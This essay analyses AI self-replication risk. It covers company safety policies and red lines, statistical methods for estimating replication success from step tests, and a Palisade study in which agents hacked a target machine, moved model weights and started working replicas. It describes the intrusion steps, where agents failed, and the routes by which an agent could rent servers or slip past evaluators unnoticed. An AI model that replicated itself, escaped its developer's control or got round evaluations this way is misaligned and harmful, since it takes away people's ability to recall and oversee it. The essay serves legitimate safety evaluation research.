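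Whether the model can get at its weights depends on how well its developer guards them, so its confinement is not a property of the model itself. A model that is good at breaking into other people's systems may also be good at breaking into its developer's. A small lapse in security could make premise 1 true in this case. A confined model could also install somebody else's open model on other machines, as Opus 4.6 did in the Palisade test, though those copies would be much weaker than the model that made them.

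The third case, the weak model that spreads and does little else, is the reverse. It might resemble the small models that Zhou and Freeman ran on cheap devices. Copying alone can do some harm. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but it still disrupted banks, airlines and other businesses by flooding networks with traffic. This kind of harm and its remedy are familiar, though, and it wouldn't justify treating replication as a special danger.

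This supports the view that replication matters only in combination with other abilities. Live Science mentions a September 2025 study whose researchers argued that autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools matter far more than whether a model can start another copy of itself. That seems correct about replication on its own, but it is less convincing as a reason to stop paying attention to replication. Replication multiplies what a system can already do. It adds almost nothing to a system that can do little, but a thousand copies of a system that can defraud one person at a time can defraud a thousand. It also takes away the developer's ability to recall the system.

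The four premises therefore show only that replication would bring a new kind of harm in a system that can also survive people's efforts to remove it and cause serious harm. Without those abilities, a replicating system is a nuisance. A system that has them can cause a more conventional catastrophe even if it can't replicate.

### A bundle of ordinary skills

Another objection is that replication is not a distinct ability. Watkins described what the Palisade agents did as "a sequence of fairly standard cybersecurity intrusion tasks". Each step is ordinary work for a hacker or a system administrator, and a model that is good at such work will also be good at it when the files it copies are its own weights.

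This is a convincing account of the ability. It gives good reason not to expect a special moment at which models learn to replicate, though the ability may still appear abruptly because many steps must succeed in a row. It also suggests that a developer could rely on tests of general skill in software and security and skip the tests of replication.

The bundle view is a good argument against a jump in ability but a weak one against a change in the kind of harm. Skills that are individually familiar can have a joint effect that none of them has alone, and a tester who only looks at the skills one by one could miss it. Similarly, a germ's ability to survive on door handles and its tendency to make people cough are each unremarkable, but together they can decide whether there is an epidemic. Some people who dismiss replication as "just hacking" seem to treat ability and harm as the same question.

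### Red lines

Scientists proposed limits on AI replication years before any system could breach them. The Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference of researchers in California, call for strict control only where self-improvement or replication could rapidly increase a system's "quality or quantity". Like premise 3, this condition ties the concern to growth, so a system that made one copy of itself and stopped would hardly meet it.

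The declaration by Bengio, Hinton and others, which came out of a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024, is blunter. It requires human approval and assistance for any copying, with no condition about growth or harm. This makes it almost purely a line for action. Nobody has to prove a danger before objecting, which is valuable if the proof would come too late. But the line also covers harmless cases. An agent that backs itself up to its owner's second server without approval would cross it, and if such cases become common, people will stop taking the line seriously.

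The Beijing declaration put two abilities together, copying and improving, but they have since been treated separately. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the scientists' warnings of 2024 but concentrates on AI systems that could automate AI research. Two members of the Fudan team that announced that AI had crossed the red line on copying co-wrote the paper. The leading companies have also shifted their attention toward automated AI research.

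### Replication in company policies

Anthropic went furthest in making replication a trigger for stronger safeguards, then dropped that trigger in stages. Under its 2023 policy, a model would reach AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if it showed "autonomous replication in the lab" or substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. ASL-3 models needed better protection against weight theft and stronger measures against misuse, and the company committed to pausing training or delaying releases if it could not provide these in time. The policy's list of dangers included a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use".

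In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced this trigger with what Anthropic called a checkpoint, a test of whether a model could by itself do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software engineering tasks. A model that reached the checkpoint would get further tests but would not automatically need ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic aimed to have the ASL-3 security measures in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached the checkpoint. The description of the checkpoint mentions replication only in parentheses, as an example of another ability that might deserve similar attention. Two thresholds remained, one for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and one for automating AI research.

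Anthropic explains in the change log of its current policy that it adopted the replication trigger to have some threshold while it developed a better understanding of the threats. It then concluded that the ability, at the levels it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. This is narrower than concluding that replication is not dangerous, because a model that replicates far more reliably, against real defenses, would be beyond those levels. However, Anthropic did not set a higher threshold, which would be the normal response to finding the old one too low.

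Air and colleagues write that Anthropic dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds in version 3.0, but the policy's text shows that it had already done so in version 2.0. The thresholds in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released in February, include neither replication nor the earlier checkpoint. Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite had little to do with replication. It argued that if one company pauses to add safeguards and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The thresholds are now in a table of plans and recommendations, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

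Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and was still in force in December, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and the last concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. A model meets the last threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. In the near term, Anthropic expects this threshold to apply mostly to models used inside AI companies, where they might interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the same threat first among the autonomy risks.

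In 2023, Anthropic worried that a model might get out and spread. By 2026, its main worry about autonomy was a model that stays where it is and abuses its users' trust. The newer view has some merit. A model that employees already use for much of their work can do damage without stealing its own weights, finding hardware or avoiding detection, so it skips most of the steps at which a replicating agent might fail. But the two dangers can overlap, since sabotage from inside could be one way for a model to get its weights out.

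OpenAI made a similar change for a different reason. Version 2 of its framework, dated April 15, 2025, split the earlier Model Autonomy category into three parts. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, which means OpenAI measures it for each major release and must have safeguards ready when a model crosses a threshold. Long-range autonomy and "autonomous replication and adaptation" became Research Categories, which have no thresholds and therefore cannot hold up a release. OpenAI said that self-improvement presented a plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk, but that the threat models for the other two (accounts of how they would lead to severe harm) were not yet mature enough.

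OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to severe harm, a way to measure the ability, a threat that is severe enough, an outcome that is net new, and harm that is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Judging by the test cases, the last two are the hardest for replication to meet. Whether the outcome is net new depends on how well agents adapt, and whether the harm is impossible to remedy depends on premise 3. OpenAI's caution was therefore defensible in 2025. But an immature threat model is a reason to do the research quickly, and the only response OpenAI lists for progress in this area is to make replication a Tracked Category.

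OpenAI defines autonomous replication and adaptation as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. This definition includes premise 4, so an agent that copied itself widely without causing severe harm would not qualify. The definition also excludes anything that relies on an ability in a Tracked Category. Cybersecurity is one of these categories, so an agent that spreads by breaking into computers, like those in the Palisade study, would fall under OpenAI's rules on hacking instead.

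Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and the company said this required stronger safeguards. An agent that had to break into well-defended machines to spread would probably reach the hacking threshold first, so a separate threshold for replication would add little. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework by August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so its treatment of replication may change again.

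The dates only partly support the suspicion that both companies dropped the trigger because their models were about to set it off. Anthropic made its change in October 2024 and OpenAI in April 2025. Opus 4, released a month after OpenAI's change, completed the Palisade task in 6% of runs, and GPT-5, released three months after Opus 4, completed it in none of its 47 runs. But the Fudan team had by then reported that much weaker models copied themselves into containers that people provided. A trigger based on simple tasks might well have gone off early, which fits Anthropic's explanation that its original level was too low to be useful.

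Public bodies have mostly treated replication as something to watch. The UK's AI Security Institute tests for it as a precursor to AI systems evading human control, according to Air and colleagues. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists self-replication among many abilities that companies should consider when looking for serious risks, but it does not set a level of replication at which a company must act.

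Google DeepMind's safety framework of May 2024 had a more specific rule, a level for models that could acquire resources by themselves and use them to run additional copies on rented hardware. The company removed that level when it revised the framework in February 2025. It may be the most useful to bring back of all the triggers that companies have tried. An agent that earns money and rents servers under a false name doesn't break into any systems, so a threshold for hacking would not catch it. It also doesn't need to be able to build weapons or automate research, so thresholds for those abilities could miss it too. Because it would pay its bills like any other customer, the hosting company might have no reason to look for it.

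## Estimating success on the full chain from its steps

A rule like the one Google DeepMind removed needs a test that shows when a model has reached the level in question. The obvious test, counting an agent's successes over many attempts at the full chain, can take a long time. A run can last hours, and an agent that succeeds once in 400 attempts needs 400 runs, on average, to produce one success. Runs that fail early also leave the later steps untested. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, describes a task on which Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed poor at reusing something it needed to obtain in an earlier step. Its main problem was that it often failed to obtain it.

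Evaluators therefore test the steps one at a time and use the results to estimate how often an agent would complete the full chain. Testing single steps takes little effort, but the estimate depends on assumptions that evaluators cannot check with those tests.

### What a failed step rules out

An agent that cannot do a necessary step cannot complete the chain, but one that passes each step separately might still fail the whole chain. It might lose track of a password it found earlier, or use so much disk space in one step that the next one fails. The 2023 tests could therefore provide evidence that an agent was incapable of ARA, but not establish that it was capable.

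Step tests therefore look better at ruling out replication than at showing that a system is capable of it. Even so, an agent's failure in a test does not prove that it cannot succeed. Ten failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of about one in four, and a better harness might raise that rate further.

A tested step may also turn out to be unnecessary. For example, some of the Palisade agents had the new machine download a public copy of the weights instead of sending them. Air and colleagues saw this most often with Claude Opus 4.6. If an evaluator had tested only whether an agent could send a 119-gigabyte file to another machine, and the agent had failed every time, the evaluator might have concluded, perhaps wrongly, that the agent could not replicate.

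Some runs in the same experiments skipped a step in the middle of the chain. The researchers' milestones include logging into the target machine and then gaining full control of it. On the second hop, 90 of 114 runs logged in but 107 gained full control, because the weakness in that machine let agents bypass the login. At least 17 runs therefore gained full control without logging in.

Failing a step rules out only the routes that go through it. Evaluators can reduce this problem by defining steps by their outcomes. For example, they can define a step as "the new machine has the weights", which any replica requires, rather than "the agent sends the weights", which is only one way to get them there. But an outcome test has to let the agent choose its method, so it takes longer to build and is harder to grade than a quick check of one skill.

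### How much the step rates leave open

Suppose replication takes ten steps and an agent succeeds at each one 90% of the time. If the outcomes of the steps are independent, the agent will complete the full chain in 0.9^10, or 35%, of its runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that even with 99% success per step, the chance of completing the chain falls below 50% at 69 steps. In practice, agents often do well on subtasks but only moderately well on complete tasks. On *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a set of office tasks from healthcare administration, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 89.7% of the subtasks in its best setting but only 51.9% of the complete tasks.

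If the steps are not independent, however, a 90% success rate on each of the ten steps is consistent with any success rate from 0% to 90% on the full chain. If exactly one step fails in each run, and each step is equally likely to be the one that fails, every step works 90% of the time but the agent never completes the chain. If all ten steps instead fail together in 10% of runs and none fail in the rest, every step still works 90% of the time, and so does the full chain. Testing each step separately would give the same rates in both cases.

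In general, if the steps have success rates p₁ to pₙ and P is the success rate of the chain, then

max(0, 1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)]) ≤ P ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

The upper bound holds because every run that completes the chain also completes its hardest step. The lower bound holds because a run fails only if at least one step fails, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the steps' failure rates. It equals the sum when no two steps ever fail in the same run. If ten steps each fail 10% of the time, their failure rates add up to 100%, so the lower bound on success is zero.

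The bounds are much tighter for reliable agents. If an agent succeeds at each of ten steps 99% of the time, its success rate on the full chain must be between 90% and 99%, however the steps depend on each other. For two steps at 50%, the range is 0% to 50%. Step tests are therefore least informative about agents of middling ability, the ones evaluators most need to judge.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the two-step case with a coin. If both steps need heads, the pair succeeds half the time, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it never does. The paper also explains how to avoid the puzzle. In a real chain, an agent that fails step 1 for good never gets to step 2, so the rate to use for step 2 is its success rate among the runs that got that far. Rates of this kind multiply exactly:

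P = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given all earlier steps).

Multiplying these rates does not require assuming that the steps are independent. A full-chain test measures the rates directly, as its transition rates from one step to the next. A step test instead measures how often the agent succeeds from a starting point that the testers have prepared. Multiplying step-test rates is valid if the prepared starting points resemble the situations that agents get themselves into, which is far from certain for a long and messy task.

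### RepliBench

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, is the main suite of tests for single steps of replication. It has 20 families of tasks in four areas. Some tasks require an agent to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud company, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute stresses that these tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, and that a system that succeeds on them may still fail outside the test.

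Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, but the other five may matter more for the full chain, because any one of them that is unavoidable puts an upper bound on the agent's chance of completing it, however well the agent does on the rest. The institute's later results show scores rising quickly and also break them down by area. In the third quarter of 2025, the five top-scoring models did best at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access, a difference that an average over the four areas would hide.

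The scores are also pass@10. To get the chance per attempt from a score s on a single task, one can turn the formula for pass@k around:

p = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/k).

A score of 50% corresponds to a 6.7% chance of success per attempt, the one-in-fifteen case described earlier, and a score of 90% to only 21%. The difference grows when steps combine. Suppose an agent has to do one task from each of the four areas, independently, and scores 50% on each. If it can try each task ten times and keep its progress, it completes all four with probability 0.5^4, or one in 16. If it gets a single attempt at each, the probability is 0.067^4, or about one in 50,000. A reader who doesn't know how many attempts a real agent would get can therefore conclude very little from the four scores.

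The conversion also assumes that every attempt at a task has the same chance of success, so it doesn't work for averages over several tasks. An agent with an average pass@10 of 50% might solve half the tasks every time and never solve the other half. Agents do tend to get the same result each time they attempt a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of data from METR, the organization that grew out of the 2023 evaluations team. When an agent attempted the same task several times, all its attempts ended the same way in 83% of cases, against about 60% expected if attempts were independent. An agent that always solves some tasks is more dangerous than one that solves every task at random 6.7% of the time, because it can complete some steps reliably.

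The share of tasks an agent solves on every attempt separates the two. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models five attempts at each of 467 office-style programming tasks. The models scored between 85% and 92% when one success in five was enough, but between 42% and 86% when all five attempts had to succeed. Best-of-several scores therefore hid most of the difference in reliability between the weakest and strongest models.

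### Retries, shared causes and errors that carry forward

Retries can greatly raise the success rate of a chain. An agent that succeeds at each of ten steps 90% of the time completes the whole chain 35% of the time. If it can retry each step once, its success rate rises to 99% per step and 90% for the chain. This assumes that a failure does no lasting damage and that the second try also has a 90% chance of success, which it won't if the agent tends to repeat its mistakes.

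How far a failure sets an agent back can matter more than how likely the failure is. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) compares two extremes for an agent that may make B attempts at single steps in a chain of k steps, each with a small success rate p. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, its chance of completing the chain is about B·p^k. If it keeps every step it has passed, the chance is about (B·p)^k / k!. With four steps, a success rate of one in a thousand and 100 attempts, the chance is about one in ten billion if the agent has to start over after each failure and about four in a million if it keeps its progress.

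Replication falls in between. An agent that has rented a server still has it after a failed installation and can try again, whereas one that broke into the server may lose it if a clumsy installation alerts the owner. The same success rates on the steps could therefore mean a much higher risk from an agent that rents its servers than from one that breaks into them.

Steps may also share a cause of success or failure. For example, the agent may know the inference software on the target machine well or not at all, which affects every step that uses it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which a single hidden condition, present with probability r, decides every step. Two steps then each succeed with probability r, and the pair also succeeds with probability r, but multiplying the two rates gives r². If r is 5%, the product is too low by a factor of 20. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent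 Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of agents that do tax work, notes that the product is too low when failures cluster on the same hard cases, and too high when the handover from one step to the next introduces failures that no single step has.

Wan and colleagues tested whether multiplying the success rates on single steps predicts success on the full chain. They built chains of up to 20 subtasks in which an agent had to repair and complete requests to an online service, and they also gave the models each subtask by itself. For chains of two, the product of the separate success rates matched the observed rate almost exactly, at about 84%. For chains of 20, the product predicted 41%, but the models achieved 74%. These figures leave out chains that no model ever completed, which raises the observed rate, but the gap remains when those chains are included. GPT-5.5 then completed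 73% of the chains of 20, while its average success rate on single subtasks predicts about 35%.

Wan and colleagues suggest that a model that handles the early parts of a chain tends to handle the later ones. They also acknowledge that their grading contributed to the gap, because it checked only the final result and the earlier results on which it depended. Successful runs on the longest chains typically made 14 calls to the service for 20 subtasks, so the agents probably skipped some steps, as the Palisade agents skipped the login. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from skipped steps and how much from shared causes, but both lead an evaluator who multiplies the success rates of the steps to underestimate success on the full chain.

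Errors that carry forward have the opposite effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports an earlier study in which GPT-4 agents editing code eventually got an edit right 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time once an edit had failed. Some of this drop must be because hard edits fail more often. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) gives better evidence that errors cause more errors. Models had to look up numbers and keep a running total, and they made more mistakes when the visible history contained their own earlier ones. Shortening that history helped, but asking the model to check its work did not fully solve the problem. The effect may be smaller in current systems, since it disappeared when models reasoned at length before answering, according to a summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026).

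A step can become harder because it is part of a longer task. Zhao gave two open reasoning models a task whose steps a program could check one by one, then doubled the number of steps and compared accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Accuracy was lower in the longer version in all four experiments. The longer version also needed longer lists in the prompt, which accounted for most of the drop in one model and about half of it in the other. This suggests that the extra material lowered accuracy more than any knowledge that the task was long. An agent an hour into an attempt to replicate has far more of such material in its context than an agent starting a test of a single step, including every command it has given and every error message it has received.

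Ord proposed a simpler model of long tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If every additional minute of work, measured by the time a person would need, brings the same risk of failure, then the success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about 20 minutes. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish whether it does. An agent is better suited to some tasks than others, and its successes on long tasks will come mostly from the ones that suit it, so the overall curve flattens even if the risk stays constant within each task. A general curve of success against task length is therefore a poor substitute for testing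 an agent on replication itself.

Multiplying the success rates of the steps works well in some cases. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, in over a million moves. To have an even chance of making that many moves without an error, a system needs an error rate of at most about seven in ten million per move. The researchers estimated their models' error rate in advance from a random sample of moves and found that it barely changed as the puzzle grew. But unlike most steps in replication, every move in this puzzle is of the same kind and depends only on the current position of the disks.

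### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two more formal estimates in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Agents almost never completed the paper's "self-proliferation" tasks, such as acquiring resources or setting up infrastructure, so success counts would have been almost all zeros.

In the milestone method, evaluators divide the task into parts that the agent must complete in a fixed order. For each part, they start the agent several times from a point at which all earlier parts are done. Phuong and colleagues used a solution written by a person to create these starting points. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, give the resulting estimate in a slightly simplified form:

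P(task) ≈ P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁),

where Mᵢ means that the agent has completed milestone i.

In an invented example, an agent makes ten attempts at each of four milestones. It obtains a machine 8 times, gets the weights onto it 6 times, starts the model 9 times and starts the harness 5 times. The estimated success rate for the full chain is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 22%. If the testers counted only weights sent directly from the old machine, and the agent would have then downloaded a public copy in half of the failures, the true rate is 80% for the weights milestone and 29% for the chain.

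The method's main advantage is precision. For example, an agent might succeed at each of a task's two parts 10% of the time and complete the whole task 1% of the time. In 100 full runs, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no successes, and the standard error of the estimate would be about one percentage point, as large as the success rate itself. With 100 attempts at each part, evaluators would expect about ten successes on each, and the standard error would fall to 0.43 points. The total work is similar because each attempt covers only part of the task. Højmark and colleagues prove that splitting a task this way never makes the estimate less precise, provided the milestones are all necessary and their success rates multiply to give the rate for the whole task.

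If an agent fails every attempt at a milestone, multiplying the observed success rates gives zero, which is too confident a conclusion from a handful of runs. Phuong and colleagues instead first assumed that any success rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely, then updated on the results. After ten failures in ten attempts, the average estimate is one in 12. On a task called "Implement paper", two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unaided attempts at each of four milestones. That gives an average estimate of (1/12)^4, or about one in 21,000, and Phuong and colleagues reported an upper limit of less than one in 2,700.

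Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used these forty failures to estimate how many attempts at single milestones an agent could make before its risk of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. They found that it could make at least 169 attempts if each failure sends it back to the start, or ten if it keeps its progress. Their analysis assumes that the prepared starting points were realistic and that the attempts had no hidden cause in common, so the true numbers could be lower.

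They also calculated how many failed tests an evaluator would need to support a stricter claim, that an agent making a million attempts has at most a one in 10,000 chance of completing four milestones. The number is about 1,200 if failures erase progress. If they don't, it is about 16 million, which is more than anyone will run. Failed step tests are therefore a weak basis for ruling out replication by a widely used agent that can save its progress.

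### Expert best-of-N

The other method handles milestones that an agent never passes by itself. Each time the agent has to act, the evaluators have the model propose N different actions and sort them by how probable the model considers them. An expert then picks the first one that seems likely to help. The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the agent has received. Picking the action in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, and the estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone is

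P(task) ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × … × 1/(iₖ(iₖ + 1)),

where i₁ to iₖ are the positions of the chosen actions.

If an agent needs three actions and the expert picks those in positions 1, 3 and 2, the factors are 1/2, 1/12 and 1/6. Their product is 1/144, or 0.7%, which corresponds to about 7.2 bits of help. The factors come from information theory. The values 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add to 1, so they can serve as probabilities for where the useful action will be, with the top of the list most likely. However, they are guessed in advance and do not depend on how many of the proposed actions would have worked.

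The method's main flaw is that the formula halves the estimate even when nearly every proposed action would work and the expert's choice makes no difference. If the expert takes the top action at each of eight steps, the estimate is 1/256, or 0.4%, even if the agent would have taken the same actions without help.

### How far off the estimates were

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten tasks that agents could complete often enough for the researchers to count successes directly. The agents, built on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, had to use a command line, write short programs and solve logic or mathematics problems. Each task had two to eight milestones. The researchers chose tasks in which each part depended on the one before, which should favor the milestone method. They ran every task 100 times from start to finish and attempted each milestone 100 times. For the later milestones, they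 started the agent from one of its own successful runs instead of a solution written by a person. For expert best-of-N, they used three guided runs per task, with 16 proposed actions at each step.

They graded the full runs in two ways. Strict grading required the agent to submit the right answer at every milestone, in order. The other method counted only the final answer. The table shows results for five of the tasks and the averages over all ten.

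| Task | All milestones right | Final answer right | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Calculating quantities of freon | 58% | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Following puzzles through folders | 46% | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Debugging a program | 30% | 40% | 36% | 5% |
| Modifying a script twice | 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
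| Average of all ten tasks | 46% | 58% | 44% | 3% |

Under strict grading, the milestone method did well. The true rate was above its upper limit for only one task, the script that agents had to modify twice. When only the final answer counted, the milestone estimate was too low for all ten tasks, by 14 percentage points on average, and the true rate was above the upper limit for seven of them. Expert best-of-N estimates were far too low for every task and were barely related to task difficulty. The method gave the same 0.4% estimate for the doubling task, which the agent almost always completed, and the much harder puzzle hunt.

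The milestone method underestimated agents' success because they often reached the right answer without passing every checkpoint in the prescribed way. This happened even on tasks that the researchers had picked for their fixed order. Replication can be done in far more ways, since an agent can rent a machine or break into one, and send the weights or download them. An evaluator who writes down one sequence of milestones and multiplies their probabilities will therefore tend to underestimate the risk, which is more dangerous in a safety test than overestimating it.

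The size of the bias is much less certain than its direction. None of the ten tasks resembled replication, and most had only two or three milestones. Success rates also had to be high enough to count successes directly, while both methods are meant for tasks where that is impossible. The script task comes closest to those conditions, and the milestone method had its largest relative error there, with an estimate 30 times too low. But this comparison rests on three successes in 100 runs.

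Højmark and colleagues argue that no formula for converting bits of help into a success rate can fix expert best-of-N. Suppose someone adds trivial steps, such as printing a greeting, to the end of an easy task. Each step adds at least a bit of help but hardly changes the success rate. With enough of them, the easy task has the same number of bits as a hard one, so any such formula would give both the same success rate. The argument is sound for this way of counting help, but it doesn't rule out methods that count how many of the proposed actions would have worked.

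### Better estimates of rare successes

Højmark and colleagues recommended borrowing from the statistics of rare events, which engineers have long used to estimate the chance of failures they hardly ever observe. One standard technique, importance sampling, makes the event more common on purpose and then corrects for exactly how much more common it has become. If a modified model produces some output one time in ten, and each of those outputs is a million times as likely under the modified model as under the original, then the original produces it about once in ten million times. Expert best-of-N is similar in that an expert makes success more common, but it corrects with a fixed guess instead of the true ratio.

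In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) applied the technique to language models. They adjusted a model's weights step by step until the event became common, while keeping the model close enough to the original for the corrections to stay stable. They tested this on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For one group of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. With 128 samples on the smaller of their two models, 95% of repeated estimates were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true value. These estimates are crude, but counting events that rare in 128 ordinary outputs would almost certainly give zero.

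Applying this to replication will take a good deal of work. Yang and colleagues used models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and many of their events were simple, such as the appearance of particular words. A replicating agent exchanges commands and results with other machines for an hour or more, and small differences between the modified and original models add up over a long run. The method also needs access to the weights, so outside evaluators could use it on open-weight models but not on closed ones without the developer's help.

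Evaluators need to estimate full-chain success from the steps only when success is rare. Opus 4.6 completed Palisade's chain in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, so evaluators can count successes on a target that easy. They would need an estimate for machines with real defenses, where an agent might succeed once in thousands of attempts. Before relying on one, they can learn a lot from full-chain runs that fail, because the agent starts each later step it reaches in the state its own earlier actions created.

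## Where complete attempts break down

In the Palisade study of May 2026, Air and colleagues published tables covering 1,153 attempts at the full chain. Agents refused the task in 517 of them, tried and failed in 542, and produced a working replica in 94. The researchers also recorded how far each run got, so their data show where the failures happened.

### One instruction, eight milestones

Each run used two containers on a server with GPUs. One held the agent and everything it had to copy, and the other ran a small website that the agent had to break in through. The agent's single instruction named the target but not its weakness.

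To complete all eight milestones, an agent had to find the website, get a login for the machine behind it, log in, gain full control, locate the model's files on its own machine, get the weights onto the target, start an inference server there, and get an answer from the replica.

A single agent did all of this in the runs with Claude and GPT models. In the runs with Qwen models, the first agent broke in and then had to start a second agent, give it the login and leave the copying to it. The researchers divided the work because one long session could exceed the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

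The Claude and GPT agents installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead of their own, so their successes are not self-replication. The researchers included these models to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up. The table shows the share of runs, excluding refusals, that reached each of four milestones.

| Model | Runs without refusal | Full control | Weights on target | Server started | Replica answers |
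|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 96% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 91% | 26% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 94% | 81% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
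| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% | 33% |

### Three releases of Claude Opus

Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs and found the model's files in 35. Most runs failed at the next step, moving about 119 gigabytes of weights, which succeeded in only 8 of those 35 (23%). Four of the 8 started a server, and two ended in a working replica.

Opus 4.5, released six months later, moved the weights in 32 of 37 runs and started a server in 26. Only 6 of those 26 servers responded, so the bottleneck was now the last milestone, again with a transition rate of 23%. An inference server can start and then fail while loading the model, for example because of a wrong setting, so a run that reached the seventh milestone could still have a lot of work left.

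Opus 4.6 moved the weights in 35 of 36 runs, started a server in 34 and got an answer in 29. The last step, from a running server to an answer, still failed most often, but its success rate had risen to 85%.

The final score rose slowly and then very fast, from 6% to 16% to 81%, but each release mostly removed one obstacle. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the share of runs that moved the weights rose from 22% to 86%. This barely affected the final score because nearly all the additional runs failed at the next obstacle, and few of the runs that moved the weights went on to produce a working replica (2 of 8 for Opus 4, 6 of 32 for Opus 4.5). With Opus 4.6, 29 of 35 did. If Opus 4.5 had got its servers to answer as often as Opus 4.6 did, with no other change, it would have scored 60%.

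Casanova-Mazet told Live Science that the trajectory was the new part of the study. The improvement is striking, but how fast it appears depends on which milestone is measured. In November 2025, the final score alone gave little reason to expect 81% three months later.

### Different ways to score zero

Three models never produced a working replica, and they failed at different steps. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained full control of the target in 9 of 25 runs but never found the model's files, although they were on the machine it was running on. GPT-5 got the weights onto the target in 20 of 47 runs, about twice Opus 4's share, but never started a server. GPT-5.1 moved the weights in 22 of 85 runs and started one server, which did not respond.

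All three scored 0%, but GPT-5 came much closer to completing the chain than the small Qwen model. It could do every step before setting up the inference server at least some of the time, and a better harness or a page of instructions might have got it past that step. GPT-5.4 had the same bottleneck. It moved the weights in 29 of 36 runs but started a server in only 12, and all 12 servers responded.

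Although GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both scored zero, GPT-5.1 may have done worse. It moved the weights in 26% of runs, compared with 43% for GPT-5. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.1 refused a third of its runs and GPT-5 only 6%, and the remaining runs may differ in other ways.

GPT-5 succeeded in 0 of 47 runs, and the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate extends to 7.6%, above Opus 4's 6%. The final scores are therefore not good evidence that Opus 4 was better than GPT-5 at completing the chain.

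### The handover between two agents

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B lost more runs at the handover to a second agent than at any other step. It gained full control of the target in 30 runs but started the second agent in only 15. Of those 15 agents, 12 found the model's files and 9 moved the weights. All 9 then got the replica to answer.

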